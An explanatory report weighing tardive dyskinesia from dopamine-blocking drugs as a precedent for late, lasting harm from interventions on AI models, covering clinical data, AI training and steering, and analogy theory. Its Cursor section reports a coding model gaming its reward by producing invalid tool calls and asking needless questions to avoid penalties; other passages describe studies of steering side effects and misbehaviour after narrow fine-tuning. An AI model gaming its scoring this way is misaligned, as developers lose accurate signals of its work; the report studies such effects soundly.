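# Tardive dyskinesia as a precedent for late, irreversible side effects of long-running interventions on AI models

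## D2 blockers, tardive dyskinesia and interventions on AI models

Tardive dyskinesia (TD) is a disorder of involuntary, repetitive movements, often of the mouth and tongue. It develops in some people after months or years on a drug that blocks dopamine, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. The movements often continue after the patient stops taking the drug. Most of these drugs are antipsychotics, the standard medicines for schizophrenia, which came into wide use in the 1950s. Schönecker described the movements in 1957, according to the clinical reference work StatPearls (2026). Faurbye and colleagues named the disorder in 1964, according to *From assessment to intervention* (Matthews, 2025). "Tardive" comes from the Latin *tardus*, late.

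Antipsychotics helped patients within weeks, while TD took months or years to show. Developers shape the behaviour of AI models through long training and through measures that stay on while people use the models, and much of the testing takes place before release. A measure that works well on an AI model at first might also do harm that appears late and outlasts the measure. No published work appears to make this comparison in detail, and the links between the medical and AI findings are reasoning by analogy.

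### Dopamine and the D2 receptor

A nerve cell that releases dopamine affects its neighbours through receptors, proteins on the receiving cells that relay the signal. D2 blockers are drugs that occupy the D2 receptor, one of several kinds of dopamine receptor, and stop dopamine from acting there. They include most antipsychotics and metoclopramide, a common anti-nausea drug.

D2 receptors are plentiful in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that uses two pathways to help select some movements and suppress others. The direct pathway promotes movement, and dopamine excites its cells through D1 receptors. The indirect pathway restrains movement, and dopamine inhibits its cells through D2 receptors. Dopamine therefore promotes movement through both pathways. A D2 blocker stops dopamine from inhibiting the indirect pathway, so that pathway becomes more active and the patient moves less.

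The striatum is also involved in thought and motivation, and the drugs' benefit probably arises there. The usual account is that people in a psychotic episode release too much dopamine in the striatum. Because dopamine marks events as important, the excess makes ordinary events seem important too, which leads to delusions. A D2 blocker doesn't stop the excess release, but it weakens the effect on the receiving cells. In *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control*, Joseph, Adams and colleagues (2026) judge the drugs highly effective at treating the "positive" symptoms of schizophrenia, such as delusions and hallucinations, and at preventing their return. They find that the drugs neither improve nor worsen the "negative" symptoms, such as loss of will and social withdrawal. A drug taken by mouth reaches the whole striatum, so a dose that treats psychosis also affects movement.

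### How much blockade a patient needs

Researchers can measure the blockade in living patients with positron emission tomography (PET). The patient receives a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to D2 receptors, and a scanner measures how much of it collects in the striatum. An antipsychotic binds to some of the same receptors, leaving fewer for the tracer. The drop in tracer binding gives the drug's occupancy, the share of receptors it is bound to.

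The review *PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* covers the studies that established the useful range of D2 occupancy. Farde and colleagues scanned patients who had responded to treatment and found occupancy above 70% on every drug except clozapine. Two of the other studies were double-blind. In one, Nordström and colleagues linked 70% occupancy to a halving of scores on a standard symptom scale. In the other, Kapur and colleagues found that benefit began at 65% and the risk of movement side effects at 78%. Another review, *Potential Mechanisms for Why Not All Antipsychotics Are Able to Occupy Dopamine*, gives 60 to 75% as the occupancy a drug needs to work. About 65 to 75% is a fair summary for most drugs and most adults. Older patients do best at around 50 to 60%, according to the systematic review *EANM perspective on clinical PET and SPECT imaging in schizophrenia-spectrum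 disorders*.

The margin is narrow. Occupancy follows a saturation curve, rising steeply at low doses and flattening at high ones. In its simplest form,

occupancy = C / (C + K),

where C is the concentration of the drug and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. At 65% occupancy C is about 1.9 times K, and at 78% it is about 3.5 times K. Less than a doubling of the concentration thus separates Kapur's threshold for benefit from his threshold for side effects.

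Above that second threshold, many patients develop drug-induced parkinsonism. They become slow and stiff and may have a tremor, much as in Parkinson's disease, in which the cells that make dopamine die. The meta-analysis *Antipsychotic dose, dopamine D2 receptor occupancy and extrapyramidal side-effects* pooled trials at different doses and found that the odds of movement side effects roughly doubled at doses corresponding to 75 to 85% occupancy. Some drugs are exceptions. Aripiprazole can occupy up to 95% of receptors at ordinary doses, but it is a partial agonist, which weakly activates the receptors it occupies. Quetiapine relieves symptoms with low or short-lived occupancy.

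### Movement disorders that come early

Clinicians have to tell TD apart from a group of early side effects that includes parkinsonism. *Differentiating tardive dyskinesia* (Hauser, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) gives typical onset times for each, counted from the first dose or, in some cases, from a dose increase.

| Disorder | What it looks like | Usual onset | After the drug stops |
|---|---|---|---|
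| Acute dystonia | Sustained muscle contractions that twist the neck, jaw or eyes | Often within hours; 95% of cases within 5 days | Resolves |
| Akathisia | Inner restlessness and an urge to move | 90% of cases within 90 days | Resolves, except in a less common late form |
| Parkinsonism | Slowness, stiffness, tremor at rest | 50 to 75% of cases within a month, 90% within 3 months | Resolves within weeks or months in most patients |
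| Tardive dyskinesia | Irregular or repetitive movements, often of the mouth and tongue | Months to years | Usually continues |

The separation is good but not perfect. Parkinsonism occasionally starts years into treatment. In about 15% of cases it persists after the patient stops the drug or changes the dose, which suggests that Parkinson's disease may already have been developing.

The response to a change of dose helps distinguish parkinsonism from TD better than timing alone. Parkinsonism comes from too much D2 blockade, so it eases when the doctor lowers the dose. A lower dose often makes TD worse, and can reveal it for the first time. Anticholinergic drugs, which doctors often prescribe for parkinsonism, can also worsen the movements of TD, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to harmful treatment. For this reason, Hauser and colleagues object to grouping all movement disorders from antipsychotics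 under the label "extrapyramidal symptoms".

### Tardive dyskinesia in the clinic

TD tends to begin subtly. A patient may first mention restlessness, tightness in the face or trouble controlling the tongue. According to StatPearls, the movements usually start around the mouth, with smacking lips, a tongue that pushes out and a jaw that shifts from side to side, and may later spread to the limbs and trunk. The fingers may move as if playing a piano, the feet may march on the spot and the body may rock. Less often, TD affects the breathing muscles, and the patient grunts or breathes irregularly. Tiredness and stress make the movements worse, and sleep may ease them.

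The consequences range from slight to disabling. Patients bite their tongues, grind down their teeth and have difficulty eating and speaking. Matthews cites a survey of outpatients with possible TD in which 70 to 80% were aware of their movements and 50 to 60% felt self-conscious or embarrassed. More than 30% reported at least some effect on their usual activities, productivity and social life. Because some patients don't notice their movements, a clinician who waits for complaints will miss cases.

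The standard instrument for detecting tardive dyskinesia is the 12-item Abnormal Involuntary Movement Scale (AIMS). The examiner rates abnormal movements from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) in each of seven areas: the muscles of facial expression, the lips and the area around them, the jaw, the tongue, the arms, the legs and the trunk. These ratings add up to a total dyskinesia score of 0 to 28. The remaining items cover overall severity, incapacity, the patient's awareness of the movements and the state of the teeth. The American Psychiatric Association recommends a baseline examination with a scale such as AIMS, repeated every 6 months for patients at high risk and every 12 months for others.

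Matthews acknowledges that AIMS has weaknesses. The original instructions leave a good deal to the examiner's judgment, so two clinicians can rate the same patient differently. TD also waxes and wanes, and symptoms may be mild during a short appointment. The score measures movement but reflects little of the burden on the patient. Someone who scores 3 in one body region may be rated as mild overall while struggling to speak.

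Clinicians also require a minimum exposure before diagnosing TD. Joseph and colleagues give it as 3 months from the start of treatment, or 1 month in people over 60. This minimum is a convention for classifying cases and does not mark a safe period. Hauser and colleagues note that TD can appear after only weeks of treatment.

Hauser and colleagues define TD as "persistent, irreversible", while Matthews and StatPearls call it "potentially irreversible". The second description fits the evidence better because a minority of patients recover.

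### How common it is

The best overall figure comes from a meta-analysis of 41 studies published since 2000, which Joseph and colleagues summarise. In that analysis, 25.3% of people who had taken D2 blockers had TD. About three quarters of participants had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Prevalence was 30% in people on first-generation antipsychotics, which date from the 1950s onward, and 20.7% in people on the newer second-generation drugs.

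The second figure includes people who had taken older drugs earlier in life, so the modest gap between the generations may understate the real difference. Hauser and colleagues report a prevalence of 7% in patients who had taken only second-generation drugs. That figure probably makes the newer drugs look safer than they are, because these patients are likely to be younger and to have spent less time on treatment.

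A health registry study of 164,417 people who had taken antipsychotics found TD in only 0.8%. Some of the difference from the 25.3% estimate must be due to who was in the registry, since most of these patients did not have schizophrenia and many may have taken the drugs only briefly. Some is probably due to method, because a registry includes only the cases that clinicians happened to diagnose, while a prevalence study examines people for TD. The 25.3% estimate is also for *presumed* TD, and the drugs do not account for every case, since a separate meta-analysis found similar movements in 7% of people with psychosis who had never taken a D2 blocker. All of these figures measure how many people have the disorder at a given time, not how many develop it each year.

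### Weights, training and checkpoints

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful output, as the AI news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to the text it receives.

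Training has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, such as a few thousand well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

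Unlike methods that change the whole network, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Developers can store the added weights separately and remove them later.

Developers save checkpoints, copies of a model's weights at particular moments, and can choose the best of them. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model for twelve passes through the data, saved a checkpoint after each pass and tested all twelve. The eighth had the lowest failure rate, 19.6%, and they adopted it. Developers can also return an earlier checkpoint to service if a later version misbehaves. Medicine has no equivalent for tardive dyskinesia, because a neurologist cannot restore a patient's striatum to its state before the first tablet.

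### Two kinds of intervention

In this report, an intervention is anything a developer does to a model to shape its behaviour. Some interventions, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, change the model's weights. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one example. The effects of these interventions last until further training alters them or the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint.

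Other interventions act only while the model runs. The simplest is an instruction, which is text that the developer places before the user's message. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. In steering, researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait, such as a tendency to refuse, and add a vector along that direction each time the model computes a response. None of these interventions changes the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once they are switched off and a new conversation starts.

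A D2 blocker resembles the second kind in that it acts only while it is in the body. But the brain changes continually, and it can change in response to the drug. A run-time measure could have a comparable lasting effect on an AI model only if some part of the working system, either the weights or whatever the system stores between conversations, keeps changing while the measure is in place.

### Learning after release

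The weights of the best-known models stay fixed after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect feedback and train a new version, but the version people are talking to does not learn from them. In May 2026 Dennis and colleagues wrote that the major platforms never update weights for individual users. No developer of a flagship model seems to have announced a change since. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because companies publish little about how often they replace the model behind a product.

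Several assistants now have a memory, kept as stored text, that carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, that gradually learns a user's preferences, projects and constraints and is meant to work over several years. Anthropic's Claude keeps a memory summary that users can read and edit, according to a company announcement that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in September 2025. Such text can influence a model's answers for as long as it is stored, but it doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI lets users correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers about them. Chats and saved memories can also affect the weights, though more slowly. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use them to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

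The experiment by Dennis and colleagues shows why there is pressure to go further. They simulated ten long software projects and asked a small model 1,146 questions about them. The model answered 90.1% correctly with the whole original conversation in view. After three rounds of summarising the conversation and adding new work, which is roughly how coding assistants handle long projects, it answered 36.8% correctly. When the researchers trained the same information into a LoRA adapter, the model scored 80.4% with no conversation in view. The projects were simulated and the model was far smaller than commercial ones, but the gap is large. The start-up Engram, which the investment firm Sequoia Capital profiles in *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

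The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites old abilities. According to the Oxford article, the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model that kept learning could lose them too.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, already retrains its widely used model, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, spring 2026) describes the method. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions and turns users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new checkpoint. The cycle takes about five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting the next edit, Cursor earlier reported 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. Everyone gets the same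 checkpoint, which is fixed while it serves users, so no individual user's copy learns separately. Over weeks, though, the shared model changes in response to its own deployment.

Some of the changes were unwelcome. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid call. Because broken calls were never penalized, the model began to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. A less obvious problem arose because part of the score depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking questions is often right, but nothing in the scoring discouraged asking too many, and the share of requests that ended in an edit fell. Jackson and colleagues say the decline would have been steep if they had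 not intervened. They noticed it in their monitoring data and changed the scoring.

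## The argument from tardive dyskinesia to AI, premise by premise

The argument that TD is a warning about AI has five premises.

1. Sustained D2 blockade causes TD in some patients.
2. TD appears late, so short trials miss it.
3. TD often remains after the patient stops the drug.
4. TD arises because an adaptive system, the striatum, changes in response to sustained suppression.
5. Trained AI models adapt in a relevantly similar way.

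Therefore, long-running interventions on AI models may do late harm that nobody can undo.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what happens to patients, and clinicians can check them by following patients over time. Premise 4 is an explanation of those observations, and it could be wrong even if the observations are right. The best-known version is supersensitivity, an increased response to dopamine after its receptors have been blocked for a long time, which is still a hypothesis. Only premise 5 is about AI, so someone could accept everything neurologists believe about TD and still reject the conclusion by rejecting that premise.

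Premise 5 is also vague. On a weak reading, it means only that some part of the AI system keeps changing while the intervention is in place, which is true of Cursor's Composer but not of a model with fixed weights and no stored memory. On a strong reading, it means that the system changes in a way that works against the intervention, and that the change lasts after the intervention ends. Only experiments on models could establish the strong reading.

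### Three strengths of conclusion

The word "may" in the conclusion could mean several things, and the premises support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Content | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Late, lasting harm from an intervention on AI is possible, and short tests cannot exclude it | Premises 1 to 3, and the weak reading of premise 5 |
| Expectation | Such harm is likely wherever certain stated conditions hold | All five premises, with the strong reading of premise 5 |
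| Frequency | Such harm occurs in a known share of cases | Measurements on AI models |

Part of the possibility claim holds without the analogy, because a four-week test cannot detect harm that takes a year to appear, whatever is being tested. TD adds a real case of drugs that worked well in the short term but turned out to do this kind of harm. The claim does not need premise 4, because TD would be just as real if another mechanism produced it. It does need the weak reading of premise 5, because an intervention cannot gradually alter a model in which nothing changes. Users may still find new ways to misuse such a model months after release, but that is a different problem from TD.

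The expectation claim needs conditions precise enough to test. One reasonable set would be that the intervention continuously suppresses something the system normally does, that the system keeps learning meanwhile, that this learning opposes the suppression, and that the resulting change persists after the suppression stops. If premise 4 is right, these conditions describe what happens in TD. But the first two hold in nearly every patient on a D2 blocker, and by the best estimate only about a quarter of people who have taken these drugs have TD. So sustained suppression of an adaptive system isn't enough to make lasting harm likely, even in the case that inspired the argument. A defender of the expectation claim would have to explain why some patients develop TD when most don't, and then find the same factor in AI models.

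The medical prevalence figures do not support the frequency claim. TD prevalence is a share of people, and it is unclear whether the corresponding unit for AI would be a model, an intervention or a conversation. A company may also run thousands of copies of one set of weights, so a harmful change in those weights would affect every copy at once, whereas one patient's TD does not affect other patients.

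Researchers can directly measure how often interventions on models cause side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) did this for steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They studied 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and recorded how steering for one behaviour affected the others. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so the effect of steering for behaviour A on behaviour B did not predict the reverse effect. They were also largely predictable. Their size depended mainly on the target behaviour, and the researchers could forecast their direction from the unsteered model's internal activity. The study measured these effects while steering was on. To measure late harm, researchers would have to keep an intervention running for months in a system that continues to learn, repeat the tests at intervals, and test again after switching the intervention off.

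### What makes an analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes an example from pharmacology. In 1934 Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects too, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The similarity was a good reason to run those tests, but it could not have replaced them. The argument from TD to AI is at roughly the stage Schaumann's argument was at before those tests.

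Philosophers sort the features of such a comparison using terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced and Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, which here include early benefits, long use, and testing that is short compared with that use. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as a developer's ability to restore an earlier checkpoint. The neutral analogy consists of features of the original case that may or may not have a counterpart in the new one. For models that keep learning, lasting harm from sustained suppression is one of these features, and it is the one the argument is meant to extend to AI.

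Counting similarities is a poor way to judge the result. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who noted that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. Dopamine research and AI also have something in common. In *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) point out that reinforcement learning algorithms have helped neuroscientists to model dopamine cells. This shared history doesn't make late harm in AI more likely unless the shared feature also produces TD.

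Hesse therefore required that the known similarities be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and that the new case lack no essential property of the original. Physicists had an influential analogy that modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, but they later discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so by Hesse's second condition the analogy was no longer acceptable.

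The argument from TD depends on adaptation as the earlier argument depended on conservation, so the analogy fails for a model with fixed weights and no memory. The absence of dopamine or living cells does not by itself defeat the analogy, but it would if the harm turned out to depend on chemistry that has no counterpart in software. As the encyclopedia points out in criticizing Hesse, which differences are essential depends on what one is trying to infer. Checkpoints, for example, don't affect whether harm can appear late, but they matter a great deal to whether anyone can undo it.

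Paul Bartha's 2010 account sets two conditions for an argument by analogy. First, the original case must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the inferred feature. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could exist in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. For TD, this means spelling out premise 4 as a series of steps from sustained blockade to lasting involuntary movements, then asking whether a model could have something like each step. If researchers concluded that the drugs cause TD by poisoning nerve cells, the steps would be different and most of the comparison with AI would no longer hold.

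An analogy that passes these tests can make a hypothesis plausible. According to the encyclopedia, that may mean either that the hypothesis is worth investigating or that it has a certain probability of being true. The argument from TD can show that its hypothesis is worth investigating, at least for systems that keep learning, but it gives no good basis for assigning a probability.

A general law would be a much better basis than the analogy with TD. If researchers showed that any learning system develops a lasting overreaction when suppressed for long enough, they could apply that law directly to AI and would not need TD as evidence. The analogy is still of interest because nobody has such a law.

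### The selection objection

TD is an attractive precedent because it is a case where long-term treatment went badly, so it is not a random sample from medicine. Many drugs that people take for years have no known late, lasting harm. One example is thyroid hormone at the right dose, which many people with an underactive thyroid take for life. Someone who started from that example could argue just as neatly that long-running interventions are safe.

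A small calculation shows how little a hand-picked case reveals about frequency. Suppose there are 1,000 long-term drugs, and each independently has a chance *r* of doing late, lasting harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)^1000.

If *r* is 0.5%, the chance of finding at least one bad case in the whole list is 99.3%. If *r* is 10%, it is above 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but the point is general. Someone who searches the whole list for a bad case will almost certainly find one at either rate, so finding one is almost no help in telling a rare problem from a common one.

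The objection therefore defeats any attempt to estimate a frequency from TD and badly weakens the expectation claim, but it doesn't affect the possibility claim. One counterexample, however it was found, is enough to refute the idea that a treatment with clear early benefits cannot do late, lasting harm. An engineer who hears that a bridge collapsed after ten years of good service has a reason to inspect others of the same type, even if a hundred of them are still standing.

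That reply leaves only a weak claim, because many things are possible and developers cannot test for all of them. The claim becomes useful when it is limited to interventions that stay on for a long time in systems that keep learning. Developers could then test for effects late in the intervention and again after it stops.

A drug may have no known late harm because it causes none, or because nobody has looked for long enough. Late harm is unusually hard to connect to its cause, so a few of the drugs with no known late harm probably do cause some. This makes the record of long-term drugs somewhat less reassuring than it looks, but it is no reason to assume that TD is typical.

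### Alignment as treatment-caused illness

The nearest published comparison is *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) by Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who treats people convicted of sexual violence. Fukui describes alignment, the effort to make models behave as their designers intend, in terms of iatrogenesis, or harm caused by treatment. TD is also iatrogenic, but Fukui's clinical model is the offender who learns to speak fluently about remorse and victims while behaving as before.

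The study consists of 1,584 simulations in 16 languages. In each, a language model played ten characters who lived in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns the situation escalated from social friction to sexual coercion, punishment of those who resisted, and enforced silence. The intervention was an instruction, always in English and about 200 tokens long, to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive acts and to protect vulnerable people. Fukui varied how many of the ten characters received it.

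Two scores based on counts of keywords and markers measured the outcome. The "collective pathology" score rose with private monologue and sexual language and fell with protective language. The "dissociation" score rose with private monologue and protective language and fell with sexual language.

The first experiment used 150 runs of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In English, giving the instruction to all ten characters instead of none lowered the pathology score by 1.84 standard deviations. In Japanese, it raised the score by 0.77. The second experiment used 1,174 runs and covered all 16 languages. Dissociation rose in every language except German. Pathology initially fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight. When Fukui added intermediate numbers of instructed characters, the fall in the first eight languages was clear, but the average rise in the other eight was too small to distinguish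 from zero.

In the third experiment, Fukui tried to correct the problem by telling characters to address individuals by name. In Japanese, the average pathology score rose from −0.12 to +0.43. Fukui presents this as a treatment causing the illness it was meant to cure, but the data are less decisive, because the confidence interval for the difference runs from a moderate improvement to a large deterioration. The fourth experiment repeated the basic comparison with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model. In English, both had lower pathology scores with the instruction, although the drop in Qwen was not statistically significant, and neither model reproduced the increase in Japanese.

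The reversal in Japanese is therefore a finding about one model, from an experiment that Fukui describes as exploratory. Fukui also acknowledges a simpler possible explanation, which is that the characters spoke Japanese but received their instruction in English. The rise in dissociation is more consistent, but part of it comes from how the dissociation score is calculated. An instruction that leads characters to defend victims more and talk about sex less will raise the score even if nothing else changes. When all ten characters had the instruction, Llama used about 1.6 times as much protective vocabulary in Japanese and 2.4 times as much in English.

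The study's design matters more to the argument from TD than these weaknesses do. No weights changed, each run lasted 15 turns, and the characters carried no memory from one run to the next. The study therefore could not test whether harm appears after long use or remains after the instruction is removed. It is also relevant to a more general worry, that tests can miss harm when they cover only part of the conditions of use. Short trials can miss TD because they end too soon, and tests in English alone would have missed Llama's reversal.

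Fukui's companion paper, which has the same main title, describes something closer to drug dependence. In some of its simulations, a filter silently blocked one character's sexual remarks. This filter was triggered more often than an identical one that the characters knew about, which suggests that secret blocking encouraged the talk it was blocking. Fukui compares this to benzodiazepines, which relieve anxiety but can bring it back on withdrawal, so that the patient wants more. The comparison is reasonable for the self-reinforcing loop but not for withdrawal, because none of the experimental conditions removed the filter partway through.

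The companion paper also claims that harm is an inherent part of alignment and not a side effect, which is a stronger claim than any of the three in the table. TD doesn't support this, since most patients on D2 blockers don't have it. Fukui lists ways the simulated characters differ from people, including their lack of continuity over time, but still considers the comparison sound. That may be right for a study of group behaviour, but an argument about harm that builds up over years depends on continuity.

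A later paper in the same research programme, *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), argues that alignment has unpredictable side effects, citing Betley and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated ways. This finding is good evidence that a narrow change to the weights can have broad effects, but it is weak evidence about the side effects of safety measures, because training a model to write insecure code is not a safety measure.

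### Steering and reward as drugs

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, and strong steering to obsessive-compulsive disorder or a delusion. A commenter drew a more direct comparison with drugs, saying that the strength of a steering vector is like a dose, and that a person who has taken LSD may recognise the effect and try to resist it.

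Someone, apparently the post's author, rejected this comparison, replying that drugs change how the brain's components operate, whereas a steering vector can insert specific content, and that no drug makes people believe they have a particular name. They suggested that a closer counterpart to a drug would be a setting such as temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is. The commenter conceded that the effects differ but defended the parallels in dose and consent, and saw no need to choose a single correct analogy.

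The reply has a point about D2 blockers, which act on a whole class of receptors and don't target particular beliefs. But the dispute makes little difference to the argument from TD, because nobody in the discussion raised effects that might continue after the steering stops.

An older proposal, made by Behzadan and colleagues in 2018, fits the argument better. They suggested that engineers might treat misbehaving AI systems the way psychiatrists treat patients. As a counterpart to drugs such as antipsychotics, they proposed altering an AI agent's reward signals from outside. An agent that learns from reward would keep changing throughout such a treatment, so the weak reading of premise 5 would hold. They also warned that small changes to a complex system can have unintended consequences, and that resetting an agent is not always feasible. They did not discuss TD or any other late side effect.

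### Who bears the harm

A patient who takes an antipsychotic receives both the benefit and the harm, and may be free of delusions but unable to keep their tongue still. This helps make the medical decision manageable, at least in principle, because a doctor can explain the risk of TD and a patient well enough to decide can judge whether relief from psychosis is worth it.

With an AI model, the developer chooses the intervention, but any harm falls mainly on other people. If a measure gradually made a model worse at recognising medical emergencies, it would harm users who asked about chest pain, and perhaps their families. They may not know about the measure or benefit from it. A judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks therefore means less than it does in a clinic, because the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not help those already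 harmed.

People disagree about whether a model can be harmed. In the forum discussion, the commenter who proposed the drug analogy thought that steering a model without its consent might be ethically fraught, and felt a little sorry for Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that researchers had steered to dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone replied that people should steer models if safety depends on it, and make amends later if the models turn out to have been wronged. The argument from TD doesn't depend on whether models can be harmed. A lasting change in a model matters because of what the model then does to people, and if models can be harmed, the model would be a second victim and in that respect more like the patient.

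## Harm that appears late

The second premise of the argument from TD is that the harm appears late, which could mean three things. With an accumulating risk, every month on the drug carries roughly the same chance of onset, so some people develop the disorder early and the total grows with time. With a latent period, the risk is close to zero until exposure reaches a threshold, then rises. With late recognition, the harm starts early but patients and doctors take a long time to notice it.

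If risk accumulates, a short trial can compensate by enrolling more patients, because ten times as many patients yield ten times as many cases. If there is a latent period, a trial that ends before that period is over will miss the harm, however many patients take part. If the harm is present early but recognized late, the trial needs to examine patients more closely and may not need to be longer.

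### New cases per year

Researchers need the incidence of TD, the rate at which new cases arise, as well as its prevalence to see how the risk develops. *Tardive dyskinesia and new antipsychotics* (2008), a meta-analysis of 12 trials with 28,051 participants, puts the yearly incidence in adults at 2.98% on second-generation drugs and 7.7% on first-generation drugs. For all ages together, the rates were 3.9% and 5.5%, a much smaller gap. Kim, MacMaster and Schwartz (2014), in *Tardive dyskinesia in patients treated with atypical antipsychotics*, quote the adult figures without saying that they apply only to adults.

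Later estimates are similar. *Tardive Dyskinesia in Patients Receiving Continuous Versus Intermittent Oral Metoclopramide* (Russo, Nathan and Camilleri, 2026) summarises a 2018 meta-analysis of 57 randomised trials by Carbon and colleagues. The meta-analysis found a yearly incidence of 2.6% on second-generation drugs and 6.5% on first-generation drugs. Random assignment makes it unlikely that doctors caused the difference by giving the older drugs to patients already at higher risk.

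The risk of TD depends heavily on age. In the 2008 analysis, only 0.35% of children on second-generation drugs developed TD each year. Hauser and colleagues cite a review in which incidence was five times as high in older patients as in younger ones. Russo and colleagues summarise a 2016 meta-analysis of older adults by O'Brien, in which 7% developed probable TD in the first year on second-generation drugs and 23% on first-generation drugs. At the 23% rate, cases should appear even in a fairly short trial in older people.

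### What a short trial would find

If a fraction *r* of unaffected patients develops TD each year, and nobody recovers, the share affected after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*.

At 7.7% a year, this comes to 33% after five years. At 2.98% a year it is 14%.

Now suppose that 300 adults take a first-generation drug for six weeks. The expected number of new cases is

300 × [1 − 0.923^(6/52)] ≈ 2.8,

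and there is about a 6% chance of no cases at all. On a second-generation drug the expected number is about one. If half the participants receive a placebo, both numbers halve.

The investigators couldn't diagnose even these few cases under the usual three-month rule. They would also have trouble telling them apart from the similar movements seen in about 7% of people with psychosis who have never taken a D2 blocker, which would be 21 people in a trial of 300. Following the same 300 people for a year would yield about 23 new cases, enough to detect above that baseline if the investigators examined everyone at the start.

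The calculation assumes that the risk is the same in week one as in year five. If TD has a latent period, even 2.8 expected cases is an overestimate.

### Does the risk rise with time?

O'Brien's figures for older adults are roughly consistent with a risk that accumulates steadily. On first-generation drugs, 23% had developed probable TD after one year, 42% after two and 57% after three. Among people still unaffected at the start of each year, about 23% developed TD in the first year, 25% in the second and 26% in the third. The slight rise means little, because the three totals may come from partly different studies.

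The yearly risk can't stay level indefinitely, at least in younger patients. At 7.7% a year, prevalence would reach 30% in about four and a half years. Carbon and colleagues found that same prevalence in people on first-generation drugs, many of whom had probably been ill for much longer. Either the yearly risk falls, some patients recover, or examiners miss cases that the drug is masking.

One large study found that the risk fell, and fell early. van Rossum, Tenback and van Os (2009), in *Bipolar disorder and dopamine dysfunction*, followed 3,104 people in 14 European countries who were starting or changing medication for mania and did not have TD at the outset. Grouping their results into three periods gives this pattern:

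| Time in study | New TD cases | Patient-years | Cases per 100 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 weeks | 13 | 315 | 4.1 |
| 6 weeks to 6 months | 8 | 747 | 1.1 |
| 6 to 24 months | 12 | 2,210 | 0.5 |

The small number of cases, only 33, and a counting method that favoured the early weeks limit how much the table counts against the view of TD as a disorder of long treatment. To separate TD from passing symptoms, the researchers counted movements only if a psychiatrist recorded them at two consecutive visits. The early visits were about a week apart and the last ones were six months apart. A patient whose movements lasted ten days could therefore count as a case in the second week but would be unlikely to in the second year.

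The study also counted time from enrolment, although almost 47% of patients were already taking an antipsychotic by then. The researchers tried to correct for this by excluding everyone who had movements one week after enrolment. The overall incidence of TD fell only from 1.0% to 0.8% a year, and they concluded that the effects of earlier treatment were not important. One extra week seems too short to support that conclusion, since earlier treatment may have lasted for years.

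Van Rossum and colleagues also suggest that the most sensitive patients develop TD first. That would make the rate fall even if nobody's own risk changed, so a falling rate doesn't mean that the drug becomes safer for a given patient as treatment continues. As an invented example, suppose that 25 patients in every 100 are susceptible, each with a 30% chance of onset per year, and the other 75 are immune. In the first year, 7.5% of the group develops TD. By the fifth year, most of the susceptible patients already have it, and only 2.2% of those still unaffected develop it that year.

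A study from Curaçao, which van Rossum and colleagues cite, found the opposite trend, with the risk of TD increasing over time. Its patients were mostly long-term inpatients with schizophrenia, and their average age was 53, compared with 44 in the European study. Older people are at higher risk, so some of the increase may come from ageing rather than longer exposure.

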